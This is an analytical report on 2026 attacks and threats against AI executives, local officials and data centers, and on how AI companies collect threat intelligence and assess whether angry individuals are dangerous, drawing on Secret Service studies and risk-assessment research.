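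His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best", pointing to the lack of injuries and the limited damage, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. She says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

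The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can be psychotic and still intend to kill. The document, if genuine, is strong evidence of intent, while the small amount of damage mostly shows that the attack failed. But the defence's account does make the case weaker evidence of an organised movement. Moreno-Gama had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and had posted regularly on its Discord chat server. The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies security threats, reports in *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) that the group and many other organisations worried about AI distanced themselves from the attack. The center found some online support for Moreno-Gama, though much less than for the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

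There is only thin evidence for the second attack on Altman's home that many accounts place two days after the first. Police went to his neighbourhood at about 3 a.m. on April 12 after a report of possible gunfire, arrested two people whose car had passed a house there and seized three guns, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). The Hindustan Times reported that officers booked the pair for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly. The police announced no motive. To count this as an attack on an AI executive is to assume that the pair aimed at Altman's house because he lives there.

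A shooting in Indianapolis was much more clearly connected to data centers. Early on April 6, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of city-county councilor Ron Gibson's home while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. Neither was hurt. The shooter left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" in a plastic bag on the doorstep, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Gibson had supported a data center in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood, and a city commission had approved its construction on April 1, Good Morning America (2026) reported. Local police led the investigation with help from the FBI, and early reports named no suspect. The authorities described the shooting as an "isolated, targeted incident", according to the Indianapolis Recorder.

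Opposition to data centers was already widespread in the county, but this was the first violence (Axios, *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*, 2026). Gibson said he still supported the project.

Officials elsewhere have faced threats without an attack. In May, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a developer was building a contested data center, resigned and said she had received death threats. In June, authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior government officials at a martial-arts event at the White House. The plotters' grievances included the amount of water data centers use. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) lists both cases as signs of escalation. The Michigan case fits well, but the White House plot is weaker evidence because the targets were national politicians and data centers were one complaint among several.

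The same report includes a July incident in Amsterdam, in which activists from Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, threw dozens of balloons over the fence of a construction site for a Microsoft data center. The balloons contained a mixture meant to eat into the concrete and rust the steel. The builder, Pure Data Centres Group, said the foundations were unharmed and the work was on schedule, according to Channel 24's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*. The builder went to the police and plans to sue the organisers.

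The Amsterdam action is difficult to classify. Extinction Rebellion explained it publicly through a spokesman, as people who practise civil disobedience usually do, but the group also acted at night and meant to damage the foundations, which makes it attempted sabotage. The activists have promised to do the same at other sites. Their action was still very different from shooting at a house where a child is asleep, and counting both as "incidents" would hide that difference.

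AI companies have also dealt with threats that never led to violence, including the ones at Anthropic's office and a reported threat that led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in November 2025. No individual or small group damaged a working data center in any of the cases above. Nobody was physically injured either, though Gibson's family easily could have been in April, when only a door stood between them and the bullets.

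### Whether attackers will turn to softer targets

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher, expects more attacks on people like Gibson. The Soufan Center's May report summarises his study for CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. He argues that AI spreads decisions across systems and organisations until nobody can say who made a harmful one, which he calls the accountability gap. People who feel wronged then look for somebody to hold responsible. Prominent executives are the obvious choice, but as they hire guards, Veilleux-Lepage suggests, the anger may shift to local officials, who have no such protection and whose names appear on the decision to approve a data center.

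The events of April only partly fit this theory. The attack on Gibson's home came four days before the one on Altman's, so it cannot have been a response to security that executives added after the Altman attack. Companies had already begun to protect executives more heavily after the UnitedHealthcare killing, so that earlier security could still have played a part. But a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on executives' security at all, is that some people are angry at their councilor for supporting a nearby data center.

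If guards are pushing attackers towards easier targets, attacks on local officials should increase as executives' protection improves. If the anger is local from the start, attacks should cluster around votes and permits, whatever happens in San Francisco. The Indianapolis shooting, five days after the commission's vote, fits the local explanation better. But one case can't settle the question, and the same person might be angry at both a councilor and a chief executive.

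Threats against a town treasurer in Michigan are outside the job of an AI company's analysts. If local officials are the people most at risk, much of the money that companies spend on protecting executives won't protect them. A company that sees a threat against a councilor would help more by telling the local police.

### How researchers count online threats

The Soufan Center has published the most useful account of threatening posts about data centers. From July 2025 to July 2026, it collected material, mainly from X and Reddit, through automated and manual keyword searches. The searches focused on data centers, so they would have missed many threats about AI in general. The amount of opposition was high throughout and jumped in April 2026. Most of it concerned electricity, the power grid and water.

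Threats were a small part of the total. Over the year, the researchers found hundreds of posts and comments with threatening language, ranging from harassment to talk of direct violence. Even 900 would average only two or three a day across two very large platforms. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings. A small minority of posts threatened council members, planning commissions or the companies involved. Many posts used memes, emojis or deliberate misspellings to get past moderators.

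Most of the violent language seemed rhetorical. People wrote about fire or killing in connection with "a data center" or "everyone involved", without naming a place or a person. Others posted pictures of guillotines under announcements of new sites. The researchers judged most of this not credible, although their published summary does not include the number of threats they considered credible.

Posts also tended to come in bursts after news stories. One large burst followed a video in May about Georgia residents who believed construction at a Meta data center had polluted their drinking water. Others followed stories about a Kentucky farming family that turned down $26 million for part of its land and a Georgia family facing the forced sale of its home for a power line. The Soufan Center thinks stories about water and homes have the greatest potential to radicalise people. That is plausible,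 but the data measure only how far stories spread, and a story can spread widely without making anyone violent.

Liferaft, a company that sells threat-monitoring software, has reported a sevenfold rise in online threats between February and May 2026. That ratio means little without the starting number, since a rise from 20 posts to 140 would be sevenfold, as would one from 2,000 to 14,000. The Soufan Center found only hundreds of threatening posts in a year, so the monthly numbers behind Liferaft's figure could well be small.

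The timing also makes the rise from February to May hard to interpret, because the attacks on Gibson and Altman happened in April. News of an attack makes people argue about violence online, and a keyword search can pick up jokes, quotations and condemnations along with real threats. Some of the increase may therefore be a reaction to April's violence rather than a sign of more to come.

Companies that sell protection also benefit from alarming numbers. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), David Britt, an executive at Salute, which provides guards and other services to data centers, described "an incredible uptick" in questions about security. He may well be right, because Iran had just bombed Amazon's sites and operators had good reason to ask. But the number of questions measures only how worried customers are. The same is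 true of a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, in which more than half of respondents named human threats, from inside or outside, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure.

Counts of public posts can also miss the most serious threats. Moreno-Gama posted on a Discord server, which a search of X and Reddit would not have covered. The known threats to Anthropic reached it through an email, a visit to its lobby and, in the AR-15 case, a conversation with its chatbot. Whoever shot at Gibson's door left a note on the step. Most direct threats of violence online were about buildings, while the two clearest attacks in April were on homes. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but they are a reason not to plan security around whatever people threaten most often on social media.

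### How much of the opposition is lawful

Figures for opposition to data centers are much larger and mostly describe ordinary politics. Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes in the United States, counted hundreds of opposition groups active in 42 states by the end of 2025. In the first three months of 2026, it recorded at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents had blocked or delayed, the most in any quarter since it began counting in 2023. Its total for 2025 was about $156 billion, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026).

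That headline makes the result sound more final than it was, because the count includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones. A six-month permit delay hurts a company, but the company still gets its data center. The dollar total also depends heavily on a few large projects. One campus as expensive as New Carlisle, at $39.3 billion, would make up 30% of the quarter's figure. The number of projects is therefore a better measure of how widespread successful opposition has become.

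Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a firm that does AI research and tests AI systems for weaknesses (Gizmodo, 2026). According to Ars Technica, 10a Labs calls the change structural and does not expect it to pass like a normal cycle. That conclusion is based on only one quarter, though the laws passed since then support it.

New York has introduced the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale (very large) data centers to hold down electricity bills and protect the environment. Voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers. Amsterdam has stopped new construction and expansion until at least 2030, and Germany allows new sites above 70 megawatts in only two places. Malaysia had its first protest at a data center construction site in February 2026, and companies in the Spanish region of Aragon face legal challenges. People there direct most of their anger at elected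 officials, as many Americans do, according to the Soufan Center's May report.

Seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Soufan Center's July report. The poll asked about local construction, so some of them may not mind a data center being built elsewhere. Protests have taken place in both Republican and Democratic states.

The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so Gallup's figure amounts to about 185 million opponents. If the Soufan Center had found 900 threatening posts, each written by a different American adult, there would be about 200,000 opponents for every person who posted a threat, and most of the people who posted threats probably never meant to act on them. A security team can therefore learn almost nothing about whether someone is dangerous from the fact that they oppose a data center.

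## How companies collect information about threats

A security team can learn little about a person from their opposition to a data center, so it needs to know what they wrote or did, when, and how close they came to a building or an employee. Companies get this information from guards, employees, letters, social media, private forums, paid alert services and the police. Companies that run chatbots can also read what their users type.

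### Who does the work

The best public evidence of how AI companies collect information about threats is their job advertisements. An advertisement describes what a company wants from a new employee, which may differ from what its staff do, but a company has little reason to invent duties.

In a May 2026 job notice, Anthropic sought a *Protective Intelligence Analyst* to monitor social media, other open sources and "deep and dark web forums", sort worrying messages by urgency and investigate the people behind them. The job pays $175,000 to $220,000 a year. Applicants need at least five years' experience and must be willing to be on call at any hour. Knowledge of privacy law is an advantage but not a requirement. An earlier version of the notice described the job as "one of the first hires" on the team, so the team was probably still small in the spring of 2026.

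That team studies individuals and groups who may endanger Anthropic's staff. A separate program follows wider dangers to the company, such as wars and crime in places where it operates. *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* is Anthropic's advertisement for someone to run that program, hire its analysts and choose its outside suppliers. The company later sought an enterprise intelligence specialist to investigate particular threats and people, offering $180,000 to $230,000. The specialist would track global threats including "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism, nation-state targeting of the AI sector", according to a list quoted by Boguslaw.

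The word "activism" could cover anything from checking the time of a march to building a file on its organiser. Anthropic also wants the specialist to research particular "actors", so the broader reading is possible, but a list of topics doesn't show what analysts do about each one. OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* uses similar language but sets a clearer limit, asking for research on "activist" and other developments that may create physical security risks. OpenAI's analysts would also investigate persons of interest and use social media.

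OpenAI was hiring for this work well before the recent attacks. Its listing for a *Protective Intelligence and Threat Analyst* (2024) described much the same job, including monitoring the dark web. The company has also advertised for a risk program manager to deal with physical threats and foreign spying.

Google and Meta have comparable teams. Google's *Global Threat Analyst, Protective Intelligence* (2026) describes an analyst who would search public sources for threats to Google's "people, property, and ideas", focusing on the employees most at risk. In *Protective Intelligence Manager* (2026), Meta sought someone to lead a global group of analysts who assess threats to its leaders. Google has a separate team for its data centers. According to Google's *Regional Intelligence Manager, Data Centers*, that team monitors threats around the clock, using public sources, partnerships with public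 bodies and information from outside suppliers.

| Company | Post | Main subject | Base pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Enterprise threat intelligence lead | Dangers to the whole company | $220,000–275,000 |
| Anthropic, per Boguslaw | Enterprise intelligence specialist | Particular threats, people and events | $180,000–230,000 |
| Anthropic | Protective intelligence analyst | People who may endanger staff or sites | $175,000–220,000 |
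| OpenAI | Risk program manager | Physical threats and spying | $225,000–275,000 |
| OpenAI | Protective intelligence and threat analyst | People and events that may endanger staff or sites | $126,400–225,000 |
| Meta | Protective intelligence manager | Threats to company leaders | $141,000–199,000 |
| Google | Regional intelligence manager | Threats to data centers | $111,000–159,000 |
| Google | Global threat analyst | Threats to staff, sites and operations | $105,000–151,000 |

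The lowest salary for Anthropic's analyst is higher than the top of either Google range, though Google adds bonuses and shares. Anthropic is evidently willing to pay a lot for experienced people, but the salary doesn't show how many members of the public the company watches.

Amazon, Microsoft and xAI have advertised jobs that deal more directly with the buildings. Amazon wants a specialist to assess what attackers in each region can do and use the findings to develop building standards for hundreds of facilities. The specialist would spend about half the time travelling abroad to inspect sites. Microsoft's *Datacenter Investigations Director* listing describes an investigations program within a "Threat and Incident Management Group". xAI's *Watch Officer (Security Operations Center)* listing was for staff at a security operations center in Memphis, the home of its Colossus data center.

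Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing, mostly describe work to protect people, while companies that own large data centers also hire specialists for the sites. If a driver kept stopping at the fence at New Carlisle and also sent Anthropic an angry letter, Amazon would probably know more about the stops and Anthropic more about the letter.

### Guards, employees and letters

Guards can notice things an internet search would miss, such as a visitor's manner or the return of someone they turned away last week. Cameras and door systems can record exact times and places. At its own data centers, Google Cloud uses biometric identification, metal detection, cameras and laser-based intrusion detection.

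These sources usually reveal an outsider only once he has arrived. A badge log shows which card opened a door, but not who carried it or why. In the OpenAI bugging case, prosecutors relied on camera footage and the engineer's searches of an internal tool as well as the badge. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* describes a similar combination of technical analysis and interviews for cases inside the company.

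Guards earn much less than analysts. Boguslaw quotes David Huerta, president of the union for Bay Area guards, asking who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Full-time work at that rate pays about $46,000 a year, roughly a quarter of the minimum for Anthropic's analyst. Low pay tends to lead to high turnover, and new guards won't recognise someone who caused trouble months earlier unless a colleague recorded it. Many guards also work for contractors, as they do at Microsoft's data centers, so a warning may have to pass through two companies before it reaches an analyst.

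Other employees notice different warning signs, such as a caller who asks where an executive lives or a former colleague whose messages have become frightening. A hotline or a dedicated email address gives them an easy way to report these. AI companies have published little about their hotlines, but these probably have the usual problems. Some employees don't want to get a colleague into trouble over a remark, while others report anyone who seems odd, though odd behaviour can have many causes unrelated to violence.

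Letters and emails to the company are useful because senders often give their own names, and an analyst can read the full text and perhaps compare it with earlier messages. The Oklahoma man who wanted a refund told Anthropic both his grievance and his plan to bring a pistol to its office. But such a message may first reach somebody in customer support, who has to recognise it among thousands of ordinary complaints. Attackers can also write to someone else. On the day of the attack on Altman's house, Moreno-Gama allegedly emailed his document to his former college, where OpenAI's staff could not have seen it first.

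### Social media and closed forums

Public social media is useful mainly because people announce so much on it. An organiser who wants a large crowd has to publish the time and place of a protest, and a person planning violence sometimes boasts about it. Bystanders post pictures of fires and police cordons within minutes. The volume of posts is a drawback, and the sample is biased towards people who post constantly, so analysts see almost nothing of people who keep their anger to themselves.

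Anthropic's interest in the "deep and dark web" covers two kinds of site. The deep web is everything that search engines don't index, including ordinary forums behind a login. The dark web is made up of sites that people reach through special software that hides their location. Users may speak more frankly on either than under their own names on X.

An analyst may need an invitation to read a closed forum, and would probably not get one by asking honestly. The advertisements don't specify whether staff may join under a false name. A false identity could give a company early warning of an attack, but it could also put a corporate employee inside a private discussion among lawful campaigners. If the company buys the information from a specialist firm instead, the supplier faces the same problem. People in closed groups also share jokes and references that a newcomer will easily misread.

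### Paid alerts and the protest that started early

Commercial services search many sources at once and warn customers when something seems relevant. Flashpoint's *Data Center Physical Security* (2026) advertises one that covers mainstream social media, fringe networks and illicit forums. Customers can draw a boundary around a site on a map and receive alerts about incidents or protests near it. Companies also buy software to organise what they find. OpenAI mentions Ontic, a program for researching threats and managing case files.

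The best documented alert at an AI company came from Samdesk and let Anthropic steer an executive around a protest. The organisers had moved the protest to an earlier time, and the alert gave the security team about 60 minutes' notice of the change. Keon Ellison said that without the alert, Anthropic's people would have run "right into the heart of the disruption".

In this case, Samdesk collected information about a planned public event and its new timing. Nobody had reported a threat of violence. In his quoted remarks, Ellison didn't mention protesters' names or files on them. He also didn't say what the protest was about, so it may have had nothing to do with AI. Boguslaw uses the episode as evidence that Anthropic monitors activists. It is good evidence that Anthropic monitors protests near its executives, but weak evidence that it tracks the people who attend them.

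Ellison told the story in a conversation with Samdesk's chief executive, James Neufeld, and the company uses a talk with the same speakers to market its service. Customers naturally choose success stories for such talks. A buyer would also want to know how many of Samdesk's alerts turned out not to matter, and how often Anthropic's staff learned of a protest too late.

### How alerts are filtered

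A customer first chooses which places, names and subjects to follow. Software then collects matching posts and news reports, groups those that seem to describe the same event, removes repeats and ranks the rest. At some firms, a person then checks the result. Samdesk says its alerts have "analyst-verified context", and Ellison says on Samdesk's earlier page for its *Inside a Modern GSOC* talk that "verified intelligence now comes directly into our workflows". Staff in the customer's security operations center read what arrives, discard most of it and pass the remainder to a specialist.

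Samdesk's *Inside a Modern GSOC* recommends judging alert services by delay, precision of location and the ratio of useful alerts to useless ones. These goals conflict, because a service that waits for a second witness will send fewer false alarms but will send the true ones later. A customer might prefer a quick alert that is sometimes wrong about a protest around the corner, but should be willing to wait for confirmation before accusing a named person of planning violence.

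Threats are particularly hard to filter for when they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 posts a day mention an AI company and ten of them are real threats. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the other posts will still produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged posts are real threats. A stricter filter might wrongly flag only 0.1%, or about 100 posts, but miss five of the ten threats.

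Keyword searches perform badly on this material because they match words regardless of what the writer means. They can flag a resident who urges the county to "kill the data center," though that person probably wants it to refuse a permit. Sarcasm is even harder to handle because a sarcastic threat and a sincere one can be worded identically. Keyword searches also miss threats that replace "kill" with newer slang or an emoji until somebody adds the new term to the list.

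Even if an analyst correctly identifies a threat, guards will not know whom to look for if it came from an anonymous account with no location. The analyst may also mistake one person with five accounts for a group, or five people reposting a joke for a campaign. An analyst who guesses who runs an account may record the wrong person's name.

Language models can do better than keyword lists because they can take the surrounding conversation into account. The companies want to use them. OpenAI asks its analysts for experience with, or an interest in, automation and AI tools, and Google requires experience using AI to check the reliability, bias and accuracy of information. A good model should interpret a resident's wish to "kill" a data center as a wish to stop the project. But it has only the text to work from, which often doesn't show whether the writer owns a gun or means what he says.

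Automated alerts are therefore much better at detecting events than intentions. Hundreds of people can see a march and an analyst can check its route, while a plan to hurt someone may exist only in one person's head. Flashpoint reports that much of the online talk about data centers concerns organised protests and "aspirational threats", which express a wish to do harm more than a plan. It also describes a "troubling uptick" in hostile language towards executives and sites, but gives no count. It warns that an attacker could use a protest as cover, which gives its customers a reason to want alerts about lawful marches too.

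### Police and other companies

Anthropic wants its analyst to build relationships with the police, outside intelligence partners and other companies. OpenAI's risk program manager would keep in regular contact with law enforcement and intelligence agencies in the United States and abroad. These contacts can provide information that public sources can't. For example, the police may know that a man who wrote to one company has a history of violence, or another AI developer may have turned him away from its lobby the day before.

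The company can't easily check this kind of information. The police may be unable to explain where a warning came from, and may hold back details to protect an investigation. The same report can also reach the company more than once. If OpenAI tells both Anthropic and the police about a man, and the police later mention him to Anthropic, Anthropic seems to have two sources even though both reports came from OpenAI. A careful analyst asks each contact how they know, because a weak suspicion can seem stronger each time somebody repeats it.

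### What people type to a chatbot

AI developers can learn about threats from customers' conversations with their chatbots, a source that banks and oil companies mostly lack. Users may tell a chatbot things they would never post in public. The company may also have the user's email address or payment details, so it can often identify them far more easily than it could identify an anonymous forum poster.

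These messages are unusually easy to misread, though, because people also use chatbots to write thrillers, rehearse arguments and test the chatbots' limits. In the AR-15 case, the man said afterwards that he had been joking. Anthropic told the police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The messages of his that newspapers have published concern only Amodei. He may have written more, but nobody outside the company can check its description without seeing the conversation. The police did not arrest or charge him.

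Monitoring chats can also detect threats only from people who use the chatbot. Someone who hates AI enough to attack a data center may well refuse to have an account, or may use a rival's chatbot. Neither Boguslaw nor Common Dreams explains how Anthropic noticed the AR-15 message. Software may have flagged it automatically, or an employee may have come across it for another reason. Anthropic's job advertisements for protective analysts don't list Claude conversations among the sources they would monitor, so it is unclear whether they can search a person's chats or only receive what the misuse team sends them.

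### What the companies haven't disclosed

No AI company has published how many people its security staff keep records on. The closest available figure is from a Wall Street Journal report, quoted by Boguslaw, that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking "several individuals" involved in incidents reported to police. This is a minimum, because it excludes anyone the company tracked but did not report.

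There is also no public rule on how long companies must keep or delete these records. Anthropic's person-of-interest process is meant to show whether someone's behaviour is getting worse, which requires staff to keep old material. If a man sends an angry email in 2026 and a more violent one in 2028, the team can see the change only if it kept the first. When that first email arrives, the team can't tell whether he will write again, so it has to keep messages from people who never do or risk losing one that later matters. OpenAI wants its analyst to make stored open-source material easier to find and retrieve, but its job advertisement gives no deadline for deleting that material.

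For campaigners, the most important question is who may see the records. OpenAI expects its analyst to work with the legal, personnel, information security, communications and government relations departments. Anthropic expects its analyst to protect the company's "reputation" as well as its people and facilities. These details don't prove that lobbyists or press officers ever see a file on a critic. The analyst might only warn the communications department that a speech needs extra guards. But a critic can damage a company's reputation without endangering anyone, and neither company has published a rule that would keep such a critic out of its files or let the critic correct mistakes in them.

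## How a threat is judged to be serious or not

When a security team receives an angry letter or a guard's report, someone has to decide how dangerous the letter writer or the reported person is. The usual method is behavioural threat assessment, which uses a person's conduct and circumstances to judge whether he is moving towards violence. The US Secret Service, which guards the president, contributed most to its development. The method gives analysts good questions to ask, but nobody has yet shown that it can reliably predict which angry person will attack.

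### From a grievance to an attack

Fein and Vossekuil (1998) described the Secret Service's approach in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, a guide for state and local police. They see an attack as the end of a process that develops over weeks, months or even years, and that other people can often notice. The analyst tries to work out how far along this process a person is.

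An attack usually begins with a grievance. Almost all the attackers Fein and Vossekuil studied had a history of resentments, many of them against a public figure. Plenty of harmless people have grievances too, so the analyst asks whom the person blames and whether the grievance is taking over their life. In *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures*, the forensic psychologist Meloy (2011) calls an intense preoccupation with a person or a cause "fixation", which becomes a bad sign when it damages someone's work and relationships. In a study Meloy cites, half of the 24 attackers of Western European politicians were fixated on a cause.

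Some people with a grievance come to see violence as an acceptable way to solve their problem. They may tell a friend, write about it in a diary or read up on earlier assassins. To prepare, an attacker then has to choose a target, find out where the target will be, get a weapon, travel there and deal with security. Not everyone in the study took all of these steps, but most took several, and each can leave evidence.

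Someone who wants to attack also needs a weapon and a way to reach the target. Many Americans own guns, so a gun in the house is weak evidence of a threat by itself. Fein and Vossekuil are more concerned about a gun that someone acquires around the time they become interested in a public figure.

A person's circumstances can raise or lower the risk of violence. More than half of the people in the study had gone through a major upheaval in the year before they acted, such as losing a job, a partner or a place to live. Public humiliation can also raise the risk, as can friends who are indifferent to talk of violence. A stable home, treatment for a mental illness or relatives who firmly reject violence can lower it. A respectful conversation with an investigator can also help, although Fein and Vossekuil warn that an interview sometimes makes a mentally ill person worse. Because circumstances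 can change, they treat any prediction as conditional. A man who poses little risk while he has a job and a brother who checks on him may become much more dangerous if he loses both.

The most useful advice for investigators may be to presume that someone who has only shown an odd interest in a public figure is harmless, and to look for facts that suggest otherwise. Going to the target's home or office makes the case more serious. Once the person's actions involve a weapon, the investigator should presume that he is dangerous and look for an innocent explanation. Criticism alone never shifts the presumption of harmlessness, so a company has good reason not to treat every critic as a suspect.

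Fein and Vossekuil found no profile of a typical attacker that would make this work easier. Their subjects were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had attended college, and few had been arrested for violent crimes. A later study of American attackers found a history of criminal violence in 77% of those with known records. The two groups may have differed, or the researchers may have defined violence differently, but in either case a clean record is not much reassurance.

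### Making a threat and posing one

A person makes a threat by saying he will do harm. He poses a threat if he has a motive to do it and is acquiring the means. Fein and Vossekuil give the example of a man serving several life sentences who writes to a governor threatening to kill him, but who may only want a transfer to another prison. Someone who turns up at three of a politician's speeches within a few weeks, the last time with a pistol and no good explanation, is much more worrying, even though he has threatened nobody.

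The evidence for this distinction comes from the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project, which ran from 1992 to 1997. The researchers aimed to study everyone known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. They found 83 people and 74 incidents, collected court, medical and other records on each person, and interviewed 24 of them. The president was the target in 25 of the incidents, and business executives were the targets in only three.

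Of the 83, 43 had carried out an attack, and none of the 43 had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 (7%, or about six people, according to Meloy) had directly threatened the target or told a law enforcement agency. But two-thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. Threat assessors call it "leakage" when someone tells a third party that they are considering an attack. The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's gate allegedly did this when he emailed his document to his former college.

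Meloy and Amman (2016), in *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015*, repeated the exercise for the next two decades. They searched news reports for attacks in which someone got close enough to kill, or sent a weapon, and found 56 incidents with 58 attackers. In 39 cases they could establish whether the attacker had threatened the target, and in two of those (5%) he had. One of the two had told Madonna's bodyguard that he would cut her throat. The true share may be higher, since journalists don't hear about every threat, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

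These studies began with attackers and looked back, so they measure how many attackers had made threats rather than how many people who make threats go on to attack. They also leave out anyone the police stopped because of a threat. The results therefore don't prove that people who make threats are harmless. Meloy collected five studies that began with people who had contacted public figures. Between 21% and 41% of those who made a direct threat later approached the target in person. An approach is much less serious than an attack, and may be only a disturbance at a front desk, but a security team that ignored direct threats would overlook many people who later turn up in person.

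A company therefore has to follow up threats without relying on them as its main warning. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) cautioned in *Threat Assessment* that waiting for a threat can draw attention away from better evidence. For an AI developer, a worried call from a potential attacker's sister or former colleague may be stronger evidence of danger than many hostile posts.

It is less certain how far the findings apply to AI executives. Business leaders were the target in about 4% of the incidents in the Secret Service study and were 3% of the victims in Meloy and Amman's study. Neither study covered attacks on buildings.

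### How well the checklists work

Analysts who rely on instinct can disagree about the same case, so psychologists have developed checklists. The best known is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), developed by Meloy. It has 18 items, according to *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020). Ten are "distal characteristics", background features that are usually present long before an attack. The other eight are "proximal warning behaviours", which tend to appear closer to the attack, such as leakage, a sudden burst of activity, a first act of violence unrelated to the planned attack, and a growing belief that violence is the last resort. The assessor considers each item and then makes an overall judgement, without using a cutoff score.

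*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, which Meloy co-wrote, argues for the tool. In several studies, four of the warning behaviours distinguished attackers from other people who had worried the authorities. These were planning or preparation, identifying with earlier attackers or a warrior role, a burst of activity, and last-resort thinking. Practitioners treat the four together as a sign of high or imminent risk.

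Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a review of 20 studies of six such tools, covering 1,106 people. For TRAP-18, the pooled correlation between the assessment and whether the person had attacked was 0.62, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is a strong correlation, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.77, and results varied widely between studies.

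In all the studies, researchers also assessed people whose actions were already known, relying mostly on public material such as news reports. Journalists investigate a man who has killed someone much more thoroughly than a man who only ranted, so attackers will tend to have more warning signs on record. A proper test would assess people first and then wait to see who attacked. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues found no such study for any of the six tools, although their search ended in 2021 and someone may have done one since. Meloy himself wrote in 2011 that it was circular to find warning signs after an attack and call them predictors.

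Assessors don't always agree. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In research settings, assessment tools scored between 0.76 and 0.93, which is good. In one of the two studies of practitioners at work, kappa was as low as 0.47 for some items. Two analysts at an AI company might well reach different conclusions from the same file.

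Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues still think the tools are useful as checklists, as long as nobody bases an important security decision on them alone. That seems right. An analyst can use a checklist to remember to ask, for example, whether a man has just lost his job. Any figure she gave for his chance of attacking, such as 30%, would still be a guess.

### Why most people who look dangerous are not

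Human reviewers who judge people face the same flood of false alarms as automatic filters that sort posts, because attackers are rare.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100,000 people each send an AI company a hostile message, and that ten of them would go on to attack. A first screen flags 90% of the dangerous people and 1% of the others, which is nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. Human reviewers then study each of these cases and keep 90% of the dangerous people and 5% of the harmless ones flagged.

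| Stage (invented numbers) | People remaining | Of these, would attack | Share who would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sent a message | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| After the first screen | about 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| After human review | about 58 | 8 | 14% |

The two stages work very well, since a person on the final list is about 1,400 times as likely to attack as the average sender. But about 50 of the 58 people on the list would never hurt anyone, and the screening missed two of the ten dangerous people.

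Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that a sender is dangerous start at 10 to 99,990, or about 1 to 10,000. The screen flags dangerous people 90 times as often as harmless ones (90% against 1%), and the reviewers keep them 18 times as often (90% against 5%). Multiplying 1/10,000 by 90 and then by 18 gives odds of about 0.16 to 1, or a probability of 14%.

The answer depends heavily on the share of people who would attack, which no company knows. If only one of the 100,000 people would attack, about 51 people would remain after the review, and each would have less than a 2% chance of being the attacker. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers and the screening software make different mistakes. If both see only the text of the message, a sarcastic remark that the software wrongly flags may also mislead the reviewer.

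Evidence about behaviour can change the estimate much more. Suppose investigators find that one of the 58 has bought a gun and booked a flight to San Francisco. Suppose also that this combination is ten times as common among the dangerous people on the list as among the harmless ones. His odds of being dangerous then rise from 0.16 to 1.6, a probability of about 62%. Threat assessors therefore look for purchases and travel instead of rereading the message for its tone.

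A 14% probability can justify some actions and not others. Most people would think it reasonable for an analyst to check whether the sender lives nearby, or to show his photograph to the guards. It would be unreasonable to tell the sender's employer that he is dangerous, because the claim would be false about six times out of seven and he might lose the job that was keeping him stable.

Screening messages also can't identify dangerous people who never send one. According to Meloy, 23% of the subjects in the Secret Service study had communicated with the target. If the same share held here, a company that received messages from ten dangerous people would face about 33 others who never wrote to it.

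### Anthropic's person-of-interest process

Most companies don't disclose their methods, but an Anthropic spokesman told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that the company uses a "person-of-interest process" to track "concerning behavior over time" and so "catch escalation patterns early".

The emphasis on change over time fits the Secret Service's method. Fein and Vossekuil recommend keeping a detailed record of what someone first said and did, as a baseline for judging his later behaviour.

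It is harder to judge the spokesman's claim that the company was already tracking several of the people it reported to police. If Anthropic had 20 people on its list and several went on to make threats, that would suggest its staff are good at picking out the right people, but the same result from a list of 2,000 would be much less impressive. The spokesman did not say how many people on the list never did anything, or what behaviour gets someone onto it.

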